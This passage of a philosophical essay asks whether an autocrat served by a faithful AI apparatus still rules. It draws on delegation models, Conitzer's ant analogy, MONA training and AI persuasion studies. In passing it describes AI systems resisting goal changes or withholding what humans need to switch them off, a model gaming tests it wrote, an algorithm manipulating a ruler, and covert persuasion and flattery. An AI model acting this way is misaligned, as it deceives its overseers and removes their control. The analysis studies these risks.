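A person may also defer to an AI system when his own judgment is better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can either accept a system's recommendation or solve the problem himself. Suppose he gains 60 from a right answer, loses 40 from a wrong one, and loses 10 in effort if he solves the problem himself. He will then accept the recommendation even if he is up to ten percentage points more likely to be right than the system is. The paper proposes a bonus for people who decide independently,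 but an autocrat probably has no one to pay him one.

A faithful apparatus would explain its plans if the ruler asked but, judging by the model, would have little reason of its own to explain them unasked. Aghion and Tirole also consider an agent who can make the principal's investigation easier by sharing what he knows. He gains from this in proportion to β − e, where β is the share of his own best payoff that he gets when the principal chooses. If the agent wants only what the ruler wants, β is 1. With e = 0.9, the difference is 0.1, so even a modest amount of work preparing explanations could outweigh the benefit.

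The ruler could hire a human official to understand the plans for him. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a principal who has both a human agent and an AI. The better the AI is, the less effort the human makes, because his work matters only when the AI fails. In their simplest numerical version, where the AI has the final say, if the AI finds the best project 90 per cent of the time, the human finds it only 10 per cent of the time.

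This can make an imperfect AI worse than none. In the same version, if B is 100, a fully loyal human working alone earns the principal 100. Adding an AI that succeeds half the time reduces this to 75, because the human correctly expects to be needed less often and makes less effort. Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may prefer a less reliable AI that keeps the human working, but that she should give authority to a perfect one.

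An ignorant ruler can still make some use of his formal authority. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed principal's authority is useless in their basic model only because the agent's proposal never harms her. If one of the agent's likely proposals could harm the principal, and the agent can prove that a given project is not the harmful one, she can refuse to approve anything until he does. So the ruler could reject every plan that came without proof that it would kill nobody. He would not need to know which plan is best, but he would have to name the harm in advance and be able to check the proof.

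### A promise the boss can break

Knowing more can leave a boss worse off. The more she knows, the more her agent expects her to overrule him, so he puts less effort into looking for good projects. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss may therefore gain from having too much to do. Her tacit promise not to interfere becomes believable because she won't have time to find out when interfering would benefit her.

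She could also give the agent formal authority over some decisions. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that this is impossible within a firm, because the person at the top can always take the decision back. A manager can only promise to let a subordinate decide. She keeps that promise if his future efforts are worth more to her than what she would gain by overruling him today. She is more likely to break it if she knows enough to see that a proposal would do her serious harm.

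An autocrat cannot bind himself to keep a promise to any subordinate, since no court will hold him to it. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone 2009) uses this to explain why democracies win more of their wars, and illustrates the argument with examples from the Second World War. In its model, an autocrat learns from battles how competent his generals are, and he cannot make a commitment that would let them use their expertise freely. A general who fears what his ruler will conclude from a defeat may well prefer a plan he can defend afterwards to one more likely to succeed.

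An autocrat with a faithful apparatus would escape this problem. It would look for good plans because he wants them, so he would not have to motivate it by making promises or staying ignorant. He could keep the right to overrule every decision, and the apparatus would work just as hard. This would give him an advantage over Frederick and the czars, who had to choose between controlling their servants and getting the best out of them.

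However, an AI system's behaviour may depend on what it believes humans know, and not only on how often they have intervened before. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws this lesson from the Aghion and Tirole model for systems that act strategically, for example by resisting changes to their goals. Such a system might have reasons to withhold the information a person would need to switch it off. A faithful system would not do this, but the ruler's ignorance would make it hard for him to notice one that did.

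### Allies and rubber stamps

Political scientists who study how legislatures delegate to government agencies have a rule, the ally principle, that a principal should delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to her own. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) complain in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that few models of delegation go beyond a core set of standard assumptions. The rule also has exceptions. For example, a government tempted to print money before elections may do better with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does.

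An agent's competence can also matter more than how closely he shares the ruler's goals. In the example above, an agent with α = 1 who finds the best plan only 30 per cent of the time would bring the ruler 10 + 27 = 37, less than the 50.5 he gets from the half-faithful expert. Autocrats with human servants often have to choose between loyalty and ability. The apparatus offers both, so the ruler has strong reason to delegate to it. But the ally principle is only advice about whom to choose, and it doesn't settle whether a ruler who follows it still governs.

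The autocrat approves nearly everything, so he looks like a rubber stamp, but a rubber stamp can be powerless or powerful. British monarchs have not refused assent to a bill since 1708, and Parliament does not draft its bills with a refusal in mind, so the right to refuse gives them no power. A judge may also approve every search warrant the police request, because they know she rejects weak applications and do not submit any. Her right to refuse does give her power, since weak applications would soon appear if she lost it.

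We therefore can't learn much about who has power by counting refusals. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often bosses overrule their agents, but they warn that this measure has to allow for self-censorship, since an agent may avoid proposing what he knows his boss will reject. They also distinguish a boss who approves because she knows too little from one who sees that a minor decision isn't the best one for her but lets it pass, to build a reputation for interfering only when it matters. The second boss uses her judgment each time she holds back, but the ruler doesn't, because he can't tell which decisions he might have wanted to change.

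The test for the judge was whether the proposals would change if she lost her right to refuse them. If the autocrat lost his, a faithful apparatus would still propose what it thinks he wants. The threat of refusal therefore doesn't affect the proposals, so he is not a powerful rubber stamp in the way the judge is. He is not like the British monarch either, because the proposals follow his wishes and not those of a majority in Parliament.

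A threat to refuse bad proposals deters only an agent who thinks the boss can recognise them, just as the police would not fear a judge who could not read. If the apparatus began to pursue aims of its own, the ruler's right to refuse would restrain it where he can see the results, for instance over deaths, and hardly anywhere else. Where he understands nothing, the threat would have no effect on such an apparatus, and a faithful one would not need it.

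But refusals can also teach a faithful AI system what the ruler wants, which it may have misjudged. A single refusal might affect hundreds of later measures that he never sees. He does not need to understand how a plan works for this, but his reaction to it does need to reflect what he cares about. If he refuses at random, or because he has misread the summary, the system will learn the wrong lesson.

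### Being served

The Aghion and Tirole model gives fairly good reason to think that an autocrat's ignorance alone need not turn events against him. Ignorance hurts a ruler when his servants want something different from what he wants, as in most of Weber's examples. If they are faithful and competent, he can understand very little and still get nearly everything he could have got with full understanding.

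The answer concerns the ruler's payoff, which can be high even if he has no power. The model treats α as a fixed number, whatever explains its value. An apparatus has α = 1 if it finds out what the ruler wants and does it, but also if it follows his late father's orders and he happens to share his father's tastes. His payoff is 91 in both cases. Goldman's test would distinguish these cases, but it can't be applied within the model because the model holds the ruler's wishes constant.

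It is also unclear whether the payoff measures what the ruler wants or what is good for him. This rarely matters in a firm, since owners mostly want profit. Suppose, though, that the autocrat is set on a war that will ruin him. An agent with α = 1 will propose peace if B stands for his interests, and plan the war if B stands for his wishes. Only the agent that plans the war is faithful in the sense of trying to do what he wants. The agent that proposes peace is more like a guardian, who can serve a child's interests perfectly without the child being in charge of anything.

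The model gives a stranger result if the ruler gives up his formal authority altogether. The agent then carries out its own favourite plan whenever it has one, and uses the ruler's plan only when it does not. The ruler's payoff becomes:

eαB + (1 − e)EB

With the half-faithful agent, he now gets 45 + 1 = 46, so he loses 4.5 by giving up the right to decide. With the faithful agent, he gets 90 + 1 = 91, the same as before. In the model, an autocrat who gave his throne to a faithful apparatus, with no right to take it back, would lose nothing.

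Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving an AI system a person's true preferences to selling a firm to its agent. Economists sometimes recommend such a sale when the agent's decisions affect the firm's profit more than the owner's do. An owner who sells receives a price and stops running the firm. If he instead has an AI system with his true preferences, he keeps the benefits because the system acts on those preferences, but it is not obvious that he still runs the firm.

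Most people would say that a king who abdicates no longer rules, however devoted his successor is to him, so one could conclude that the model leaves out what matters about ruling. A defender of the autocrat would reply that the abdication is only a formality, because a faithful apparatus would still carry out a different plan if he changed his mind the next day. His position would be the reverse of that of Childeric, who had the title without the power.

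The defender is right about plans on which the ruler has a view. If he wants the preacher released and the apparatus releases him for that reason, it hardly matters who holds the formal right to decide. But the model assumes there is always a best plan for the ruler, worth B to him, before he or the agent has looked at any plans. This is reasonable for a firm that wants profit. But when the choice is between cheap bread and jobs on another coast, and the ruler has no concepts for the consequences, there may be no plan he would have picked. In that case, α does not measure agreement with anything he wants.

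## Whether a ruler can want what he cannot conceive

Goldman's test for power is whether something else would have happened if the ruler had wanted something else. It assumes that he has, or could have, wishes about the matter, and the other tests assume much the same. That assumption is safe when the matter is whether people die, but less safe when it involves options he has no concepts for, because he may have no wishes about them for events to match.

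A person who is wrong about the facts can still want something. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands him box B gives him what he wants, though not what he asked for. Similarly, if a ruler wants a preacher locked up only because he suspects him of rioting, and the preacher is innocent, an apparatus that leaves the preacher alone serves the ruler's will.

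But Fred knew what a diamond was, whereas the eighth-century king has no concept of a price level, so he probably doesn't have a preference about inflation that the right facts alone would reveal.

### Seven ways to serve ants

Nobody can describe an option that humans cannot conceive, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy. He supposes that ants have somehow aligned human beings with their interests, and he writes seven short memoirs by these humans. They try to do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what a human would consider good for ants. Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is feasible and asks whether it would be desirable.

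| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges and spear anteaters, without studying the world | A disease that nobody investigates destroys colonies |
| 2 | Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | The humans farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies, and some ants die before the spears land |
| 3 | The same tasks as in memoir 1, with science in their spare time | The humans identify a deadly fungus but do not act against it |
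| 4 | Give the ants information, but never intervene | The ants learn where food is, but nobody can explain infection to them |
| 5 | Act on their science, but only in ways that ants can recognise | The humans lead infected ants away, but many colonies collapse |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ant hill and its surroundings unchanged | The ants are well protected but can never live anywhere else |
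| 7 | Whatever a council decides the ants would want if they understood | Some ants travel in spaceships, which they may or may not have wanted |

The humans in the second memoir pursue a feeling rather than the ants' wishes, so a faithful apparatus would not behave like them. But the ants could never discover the humans' motive. They would see only humans killing anteaters next to their colonies, and they could not understand the idea of an anteater farm even if someone tried to explain it.

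The fourth memoir resembles proposals for AI systems that only answer questions. Such an apparatus would leave every decision to the autocrat. But the province would then get only the measures he could understand and order himself, perhaps a few dozen in eleven weeks.

### Actions the ruler would recognise

In the fifth memoir, the humans understand the fungus and are allowed to use what they know. When they find an infected ant, they steer it away from the colony and keep other ants from going near it. The ants can recognise that an ant is being moved, although they cannot understand why. An antifungal would save far more of them, but it is too far from anything an ant could understand, so the humans are not allowed to develop or use one.

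Such a rule might not even give the ruler much control over his apparatus. He would recognise nearly every action it took in the province. He knows what flour is, and what it means for a preacher to go home or a bus to leave at a different time, but he cannot follow how several thousand such measures work together. A limit on single actions would therefore permit the whole campaign and still forbid the equivalent of the antifungal.

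A stricter rule would limit the apparatus to plans whose point the ruler can see. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training AI systems that roughly follows this rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of a whole series of steps, so it can learn early steps that help later in ways no human understands. Under MONA, the reward for each step depends only on its immediate result and on an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without waiting to see how things turn out. The system then has no incentive to learn a long plan that makes no sense to the overseer.

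In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote programs that did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that this protection may have a drawback. A system trained with MONA will not learn harmful plans that nobody understands, but it will also miss "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". Their example is a move by the program AlphaGo in a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer who approved only moves he understood would have rejected it. Cruder limits may reduce performance even more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers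 restricting how hard a system optimises in everything it does, and concludes that this would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

The ruler would approve sample plans during training, so he would not have to approve each measure in the middle of a crisis. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a single judgment could rest on an entire research project, which means he could spend years of peace studying the plans. But the apparatus would still learn only the kinds of plan that make sense to him, and these may not include the plan that would have calmed the province in half the time.

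### The council

In the seventh memoir, the humans do not hold back. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. It gave up asking them long ago, and now interprets their behaviour and the little communication that is possible. The narrator, an engineer, builds spaceships that carry ants at close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly for these ants, so they can watch other colonies develop faster. The council decided that the ants would probably like this, though its members disagreed, and the engineer no longer has time to read all the theories about ant preferences.

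Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer for the council to find. The ants would have to be different from what they are to comprehend such options. The council might fall back on a simpler goal, such as giving the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. But that would be the council's own view of what is good for ants, and would have little to do with the ants' concepts.

The disagreement matters because all the members are loyal. Suppose half of the council favours spaceships and half favours bigger ant hills, and nothing about the ants would show that either half is wrong. If the ants get spaceships, it is because the first half won the vote. Two apparatuses equally faithful to the ruler could differ in the same way over bread and jobs.

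The ruler can let his own wishes guide everything the AI systems do by limiting them to what he understands, but he then loses much of their use. If he instead lets them act on what he would want if he understood, he gets their full use, but their decisions depend on their theory of what he would want.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates the positions in between with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under "implicit" control it pulls over where it is safe. Under "aligned" control it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control it doesn't wait for a command and stops at a gym, because it believes exercise would do him good. Yampolskiy concludes that in this last case the AI is in control. The passenger can still say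 he doesn't want to go, because he knows what a gym is, whereas the ants cannot object to the spaceships because they do not know what a spaceship is.

### The ruler as he now is

When the apparatus acts on what the ruler would want, it relies on the kind of indirect liberty that Sen's unconscious patient has. Pettit argues that when others arrange for things to go as a person would have chosen, they give power to that person as he actually is only if the imagined choice follows from a disposition he has now, and so expresses something about his actual nature.

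This condition is often easy to meet. Suppose a king has always punished stewards who sold the crown's grain for their own profit. He has never heard of insider trading, but somebody could explain it to him in ten minutes, and he would want it punished too. An apparatus that punished it without asking him would be carrying out his will.

Yudkowsky distinguishes such cases by what he calls distance. At a short distance, the person would readily agree if someone explained the wish to him. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, his present self could not understand the wish at all. The insider trading case is at a short distance, and the seventh memoir is at an extremely long one. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, partly because people interfere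 in each other's lives more than is good for them. He does not apply the same rule to a powerful AI system.

An idealised version of a person can differ so much from him that the two want different things. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become the new chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Enough schooling might turn the hunter into the scientist. But the hunter does not now want the answer to the scientist's question, and a servant who spent the tribe's food on finding it would not be giving him power.

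Suppose the apparatus works out what the autocrat would want if he had a much better mind and had studied for eighty years. It concludes that he would let the province govern itself, so it dismisses the police and holds elections. The actual ruler is appalled. By Pettit's condition he has lost the province, even though he has got his way according to the apparatus's theory of what he wants.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) called this reasoning a "monstrous impersonation". It treats "what X would choose if he were something he is not" as what X actually chooses. Berlin was warning against governments that bully people in the name of their "real" selves, and here the victim would be the head of the government. He did not deny that it can sometimes be right to overrule people for their own good, but he objected to the further claim that they have thereby willed it themselves. The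 apparatus might likewise be doing the ruler a great service, but it could not honestly tell him that the elections were his decision.

One could object that the improved ruler's wishes express the present ruler's nature, because it is already true of him that he would want elections after eighty years of study, just as it is true of an acorn that it would grow into an oak. But if such facts count as dispositions, Pettit's condition excludes almost nothing.

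It seems better to ask how much of the result is due to the ruler and how much to the schooling. If almost anyone would want elections after the same eighty years, the wish says little about him. And if two equally good courses of study would leave him with opposite wishes, he does not yet have a disposition that settles the matter. Yudkowsky expects something like this with Fred, who comes from islands where nobody has heard of AI. Different possible versions of Fred, all educated for years, would probably design different AI systems. Yudkowsky calls such unpredictability "spread" and thinks that where there is too much of it, the AI should leave the problem open and consult its programmers rather than guess. The ruler could be consulted too, but he would have nothing to say about options he cannot understand.

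The ruler might also not care what his improved self wanted. Norlin (1995) reviews an article in which the philosopher Connie Rosati raises this problem for theories that define a person's good by the advice of her fully informed self. A tactless woman's adviser, for example, would need to empathise with her friends to understand how much she hurts them. If the woman herself lacks empathy, the advice may move her no more than a recommendation of chocolate pie moves someone who hates chocolate. An autocrat who has never cared how neighbours in a province feel about each other might be equally unmoved by an adviser who did.

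Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. To fully appreciate and compare a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity, she would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that this is a difficult problem, but not that it is impossible to solve. He suggests a more modest definition, on which a fully informed person knows everything that she herself is capable of knowing. This would keep the adviser recognisable. But such an adviser could not guide a ruler on options beyond his own capacity to understand, which were his reason for consulting an idealised self.

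### Wishes that need no concepts

The ruler can still have some preferences about options he cannot conceive. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he certainly would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, because he wants to stay alive and keep his family alive, and the plan would prevent both. The autocrat can likewise reject many plans he cannot conceive, because they would have some effect that he understands and hates.

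Yudkowsky therefore wants a distant, idealised self to have more say in stopping things than in starting them. If such a self valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could follow, that might be a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with more. A ruler's AI systems could follow the same principle. This would protect him from many disasters, but he would still have no preference among the remaining plans.

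He could also settle in advance how the apparatus should choose when he cannot. Pettit mentions in a footnote that people sometimes prefer to let others' preferences decide a matter, and the ruler might have a similar general wish, for instance that the apparatus always take the option that changes least. He understands this rule, and the apparatus would have followed a different one if he had given it. But he has chosen only the rule and not the particular options it selects, just as a traveller who cannot read the menu and asks for the cheapest dish has not chosen eel if that is what arrives.

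### Judging the cure

A defender of the ruler can say that this asks too much of him, because wanting something requires a concept of the result but not of the method. Patients don't know how an antibiotic works, but they know whether their fever has gone, and nobody says that a cure they asked for happened against or without their will. On this view, the fifth memoir's ban on antifungals is foolish, because if ants want anything, they want their colonies to survive, and the antifungal would give them that.

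This is right about many cases, as the example of the servant who knew the safe's combination suggests, and it removes much of the dilemma.

But the patient can compare cures only by effects that he can conceive. Two drugs may both end his fever while one also alters something he has no concept of, and his wish to get well gives him no reason to prefer either. He may be unable to judge between them even afterwards. Go players came to appreciate AlphaGo's move because the game has exact rules for who wins. Farquhar and colleagues point out that without such an exact measure, a strategy that nobody understands may be a real discovery or a bad strategy that happens to score well. People cannot in general tell which it is.

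Another reply is that rulers mostly want broad things, such as staying in power, and need few concepts to want them. Even Childeric III could have wanted to remain king. If the apparatus keeps the autocrat on the throne because he wants to be there, and would let him abdicate if he preferred, then his will decides whether he stays, even if he cannot understand the means.

The sixth memoir describes what such service might be like. The humans treat the ant hill as sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories, guard against meteorites and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes, all so that the ants, who know nothing about this, can carry on as before. Conitzer allows that some people might find the arrangement acceptable, but points out that the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. An apparatus that treated the throne as sacred might also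 deny the ruler things he would gladly have given up some of his ceremony to have.

A broad goal, like a vague order, also leaves nearly everything else open. An autocrat's wish to stay in office does not determine whether he should make his subjects rich or make them afraid. Staying in power must mean more than keeping the office, since the last Merovingian kings kept theirs without having power. If the ruler wants his will to keep counting, he must want something else for the apparatus to carry out.

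The gap between the ruler and his AI systems may be much smaller than the one between ants and humans. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With enough help, people could then contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that AI will stop there, because humans appeared only recently and there is little reason to think they are already close to the limit of possible intelligence. He also notes that people still find quantum physics hard to grasp intuitively a century after its development.

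Some evidence suggests a smaller gap. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that did not appear in human games, and used them to choose chess positions for four top grandmasters to study. In one position, most players would have continued an attack on one side of the board, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other. After seeing the program's moves, all four grandmasters got better at finding such moves. Schut and colleagues conclude that humans can grasp AlphaZero's knowledge even though it goes beyond their own.

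The result is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues had first discarded any idea they could not teach to another AI program, so the study provides little evidence about ideas that are hard to teach. The pupils were also among the best players in the world. An autocrat may be that good at staying in office, but he is unlikely to be that good at anything else his apparatus does.

The apparatus might also surpass him mainly in speed and scale, which Conitzer finds more realistic than a small gap in understanding. The ruler would then mostly lack what Morriss calls ableness, rather than concepts. Much of the campaign in the province seems to fit this case. Given a few years, he could probably learn enough about bread prices and port towns to have a real preference between cheap bread and jobs on another coast.

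## How the system's reports shape what the ruler wants

The ruler gets nearly everything he knows about the province from the system. Even if he spent a few years studying bread prices and port towns, most of what he learned would come from it too. Every morning he reads the system's summary and forms a wish, or keeps the one he had, and the system carries it out. But if the summary produced the wish, getting what he wants is weak evidence that he rules, because the system can determine his choice even when he seems free to choose anything.

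Goldman's test does not detect this problem because it takes the ruler's wishes as given. He can pass the test on an issue even if somebody else decides what he will want.

### The emperor on Capri

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that when one person holds all the power, "whoever controls that person controls the empire". His main example in the book is the emperor Tiberius. Sejanus, the commander of the emperor's guard, kept reporting plots against him, many of them imaginary, until Tiberius distrusted almost everyone else. Sejanus then persuaded him to leave Rome for Capri, arguing that an island was easier to defend. According to the Roman historian Tacitus, in the translation that Classical Wisdom publishes, Sejanus's real motive was that access to the emperor "would be under his own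 control" and that he would see most of the letters too, since soldiers carried them.

Tiberius kept all his legal powers on Capri, but he believed Sejanus and used them accordingly. Sejanus got rid of his rivals, including members of the imperial family, by falsely accusing them of treason. Then someone, perhaps the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia, smuggled a letter to Tiberius. He secretly won over the commander of the city's night watch, who overthrew Sejanus in AD 31. Until the letter came, Tiberius had something close to a blind veto. He could have brought Sejanus down, with some difficulty, but he saw no reason to.

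Harari sets a modern version in 2050. A security algorithm wakes the Great Leader at four in the morning. It has concluded that the defence minister, whom the leader considers his most loyal supporter, is sending assassins who will arrive within the hour, and it asks for permission to kill the minister first. Explaining how it knows the evidence is genuine would take a couple of weeks. The leader may die if he refuses, but if he agrees, he has killed a man on the advice of a system he cannot check, and Harari thinks he has become its puppet. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari adds that an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". An AI that manipulated an American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court and the media.

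Much of this argument depends on the algorithm being disloyal. Harari does not say whether the defence minister is guilty. If he is, and the algorithm is loyal, it has saved the leader's life. A night watchman who shouts "Fire!" also makes a king want to leave his bed, but that does not make the watchman the ruler. He would have kept quiet if there had been no fire, and the king already wanted to avoid being burned. A report can produce a wish that is still the ruler's own, provided that the report depends on the facts and the wish follows from his existing aims.

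But a faithful algorithm can be wrong, and the way it reports its uncertainty can affect the leader's decision. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance that the minister is guilty. The leader might order a killing if he hears that the minister is very probably plotting, but an arrest if he hears that one in five such warnings is false. The algorithm in Harari's story also offers him only one option, a precision strike. A faithful system would presumably mention an arrest as well, but it cannot cover every option in an hour.

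Harari's point about the single individual also applies to loyal systems. In a country with many newspapers, one editor's emphasis partly cancels out another's. When one system informs one man, any slant in its summaries, even an unintended one, directly affects policy.

### Fifty measures a day

If the apparatus takes 4,000 measures in the province in eleven weeks, it averages about 52 a day. A daily page of 400 words has room for fewer than eight words on each, with none left for their purpose, their effects or the mood in the towns, so the apparatus has to leave most of them out. There are almost 16 billion ways to choose ten measures from 52, and an honest writer could write an accurate page from any of those selections. A longer report would help a little, but a ruler who received thirty pages every morning would start to skim.

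*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a future in which people stay in charge of very powerful AI, suggests that a good selection of information is enough. In its example, Alice runs a company whose research she cannot understand. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night building models and demonstrations to explain it to her, testing them on a human colleague, Charlie, and revising them. AI systems from another company check his work. Alice doesn't need to know how the research is done as long as she learns how it affects things she recognises, just as a shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one.

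A shopper, though, knows what a kettle is for, while Alice also relies on her AI systems to work out which decisions she has to make. Whoever draws up the agenda for a meeting has some power over the result, even without a vote. Bob cannot avoid having this power, though he may have no wish to use it. His trials on Charlie also carry some risk, because they can show him both which demonstration people understand and which one they approve of, and he might not separate the two.

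### Two accurate pages

Suppose that in the seventh week the apparatus has released 60 of its 260 detainees and needs to know whether the ruler wants it to release the other 200. It could write a hopeful page or a worried one:

- Hopeful page: Market-day crowds have fallen from 9,000 to 2,000. Of the 60 people we released, 57 have gone back to work. Complaints to the governor's office are down by three quarters.
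- Worried page: After seven weeks, 2,000 people still gather on every market day. Three of the people we released have already made speeches to them. Complaints to the governor's office have dried up, as they did just before the riots three years ago.

Every statement on both pages is true. The ruler orders the apparatus to release the other 200 detainees if he reads the hopeful page, and to keep them if he reads the worried one. It obeys either way, and he would sincerely say that he had decided the matter himself, even though his decision depended on which page he happened to read.

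A competent apparatus would presumably remedy this by putting both sets of facts on one page, but it would have to cut something else to make room, perhaps the bread price. It would also have to choose an order for the facts, and the ruler may react differently if he reads about the speeches first.

The system also can't choose the right report by working out what the ruler wants, because in this case what he wants depends on which report he reads. It could predict what he would order if he knew everything, then write the report that leads him to order it. But there may be no fact about what he would order if he knew everything, and reading the report would be a formality because the system would already have made the decision.

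An honest system could write different reports on the same events. If the ruler would give the same order after reading any of them, the choice of report makes no difference, and the order is his. This is probably true of deaths, since any honest report would have to mention them and he would react in much the same way however the system described them. If some reports would lead him to free the detainees and others to keep holding them, the system chooses the order when it chooses the report. A disloyal system could use this to get the order it preferred, but a faithful system with no preference still has to choose a report.

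If the apparatus can predict the ruler's reactions, it can at least warn him. It could show him both pages and say that he would probably free the detainees after reading one and keep them after reading the other. He would then know that he had to decide how much risk to take for the sake of mercy. This would give him back much of his power over the detainees. But he would have time for only a few such warnings a day, and the apparatus would have to choose which issues to warn him about.

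### How far AI systems can move opinion

The danger also depends on how easily a well-informed AI system can change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system.

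The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how far opinion moved, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which including more facts also mattered more than tailoring a message to the person, although findings about tailoring conflict.

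Unlike a faithful apparatus, these AI systems had instructions to persuade. But they persuaded people largely by giving them information, and the apparatus gives the ruler information every morning. If he reads only a short page, he misses nearly everything. He would miss less in a long conversation, but AI systems persuaded people most in that format, and he would have trouble recognising any honest mistakes among the many claims.

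The AI systems' effect had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later. This is only moderately reassuring for a ruler, because he gets a new page every day and some orders are hard to take back. In the fourth experiment, an AI system raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, measured against a neutral conversation. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had already received the money.

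In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a much weaker effect when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 voters, who spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

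One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the people it was trying to persuade, and 40 per cent of those people never saw the argument, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to help bring the subject up. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. They had typically seen only a brief remark in a conversation about something else. Users also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

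The ruler has less protection than these voters, who could hear about basic income elsewhere and could stop using the chatbot. He reads the apparatus's reports on the province every morning, which gives them regular chances to shape what he wants.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to his position. Velez and colleagues gave people an incentive to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented some of them with a balanced view of the pros and cons and others with a more favourable one. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. A shift of this size would rarely convert a firm opponent, but it might sway a ruler who is undecided, as he could easily be about the 200 detainees. Someone with a single source of information on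 his whole country might also be easier to move than these voters were.

### Truth for the asking

Some writers on concentrated power over AI are more optimistic, arguing that human courts distorted information far more than a loyal AI system would. Courtiers flatter a ruler because he can ruin them, and officials report success because they would lose their posts for failing. In 1959 the party chief of the Ryazan region promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple its meat production. He slaughtered so many animals to keep the promise that production collapsed, and he later killed himself. A loyal AI system would not fear the ruler or want a promotion, so if Khrushchev had asked, it would have told him at the start that the promise was absurd.

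This is a large gain over anything Weber's monarchs had. The autocrat can ask for the worst news the apparatus left off this morning's page, or what an intelligent critic of his policy would say, and get an honest answer. He can ask such questions while knowing very little about the province. Tiberius could have asked Sejanus the same questions every day and learned nothing. Each answer would also have to be brief, but the apparatus would select for a different purpose each time, so a ruler who kept asking would gradually see more of what the daily page omits.

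It is less certain that flattery would disappear. A ruler would remember ordering a loyal and highly competent system to flatter him, but the system may also learn what he wants from how he reacts to its reports. Suppose he thanks it after good news and is curt with it after bad news. He never asks for kinder reports, but the system has some reason to conclude that he wants them, and it may even be right. He can want comfort and also want to know what is going on in his country, but his reactions show only that he wants comfort.

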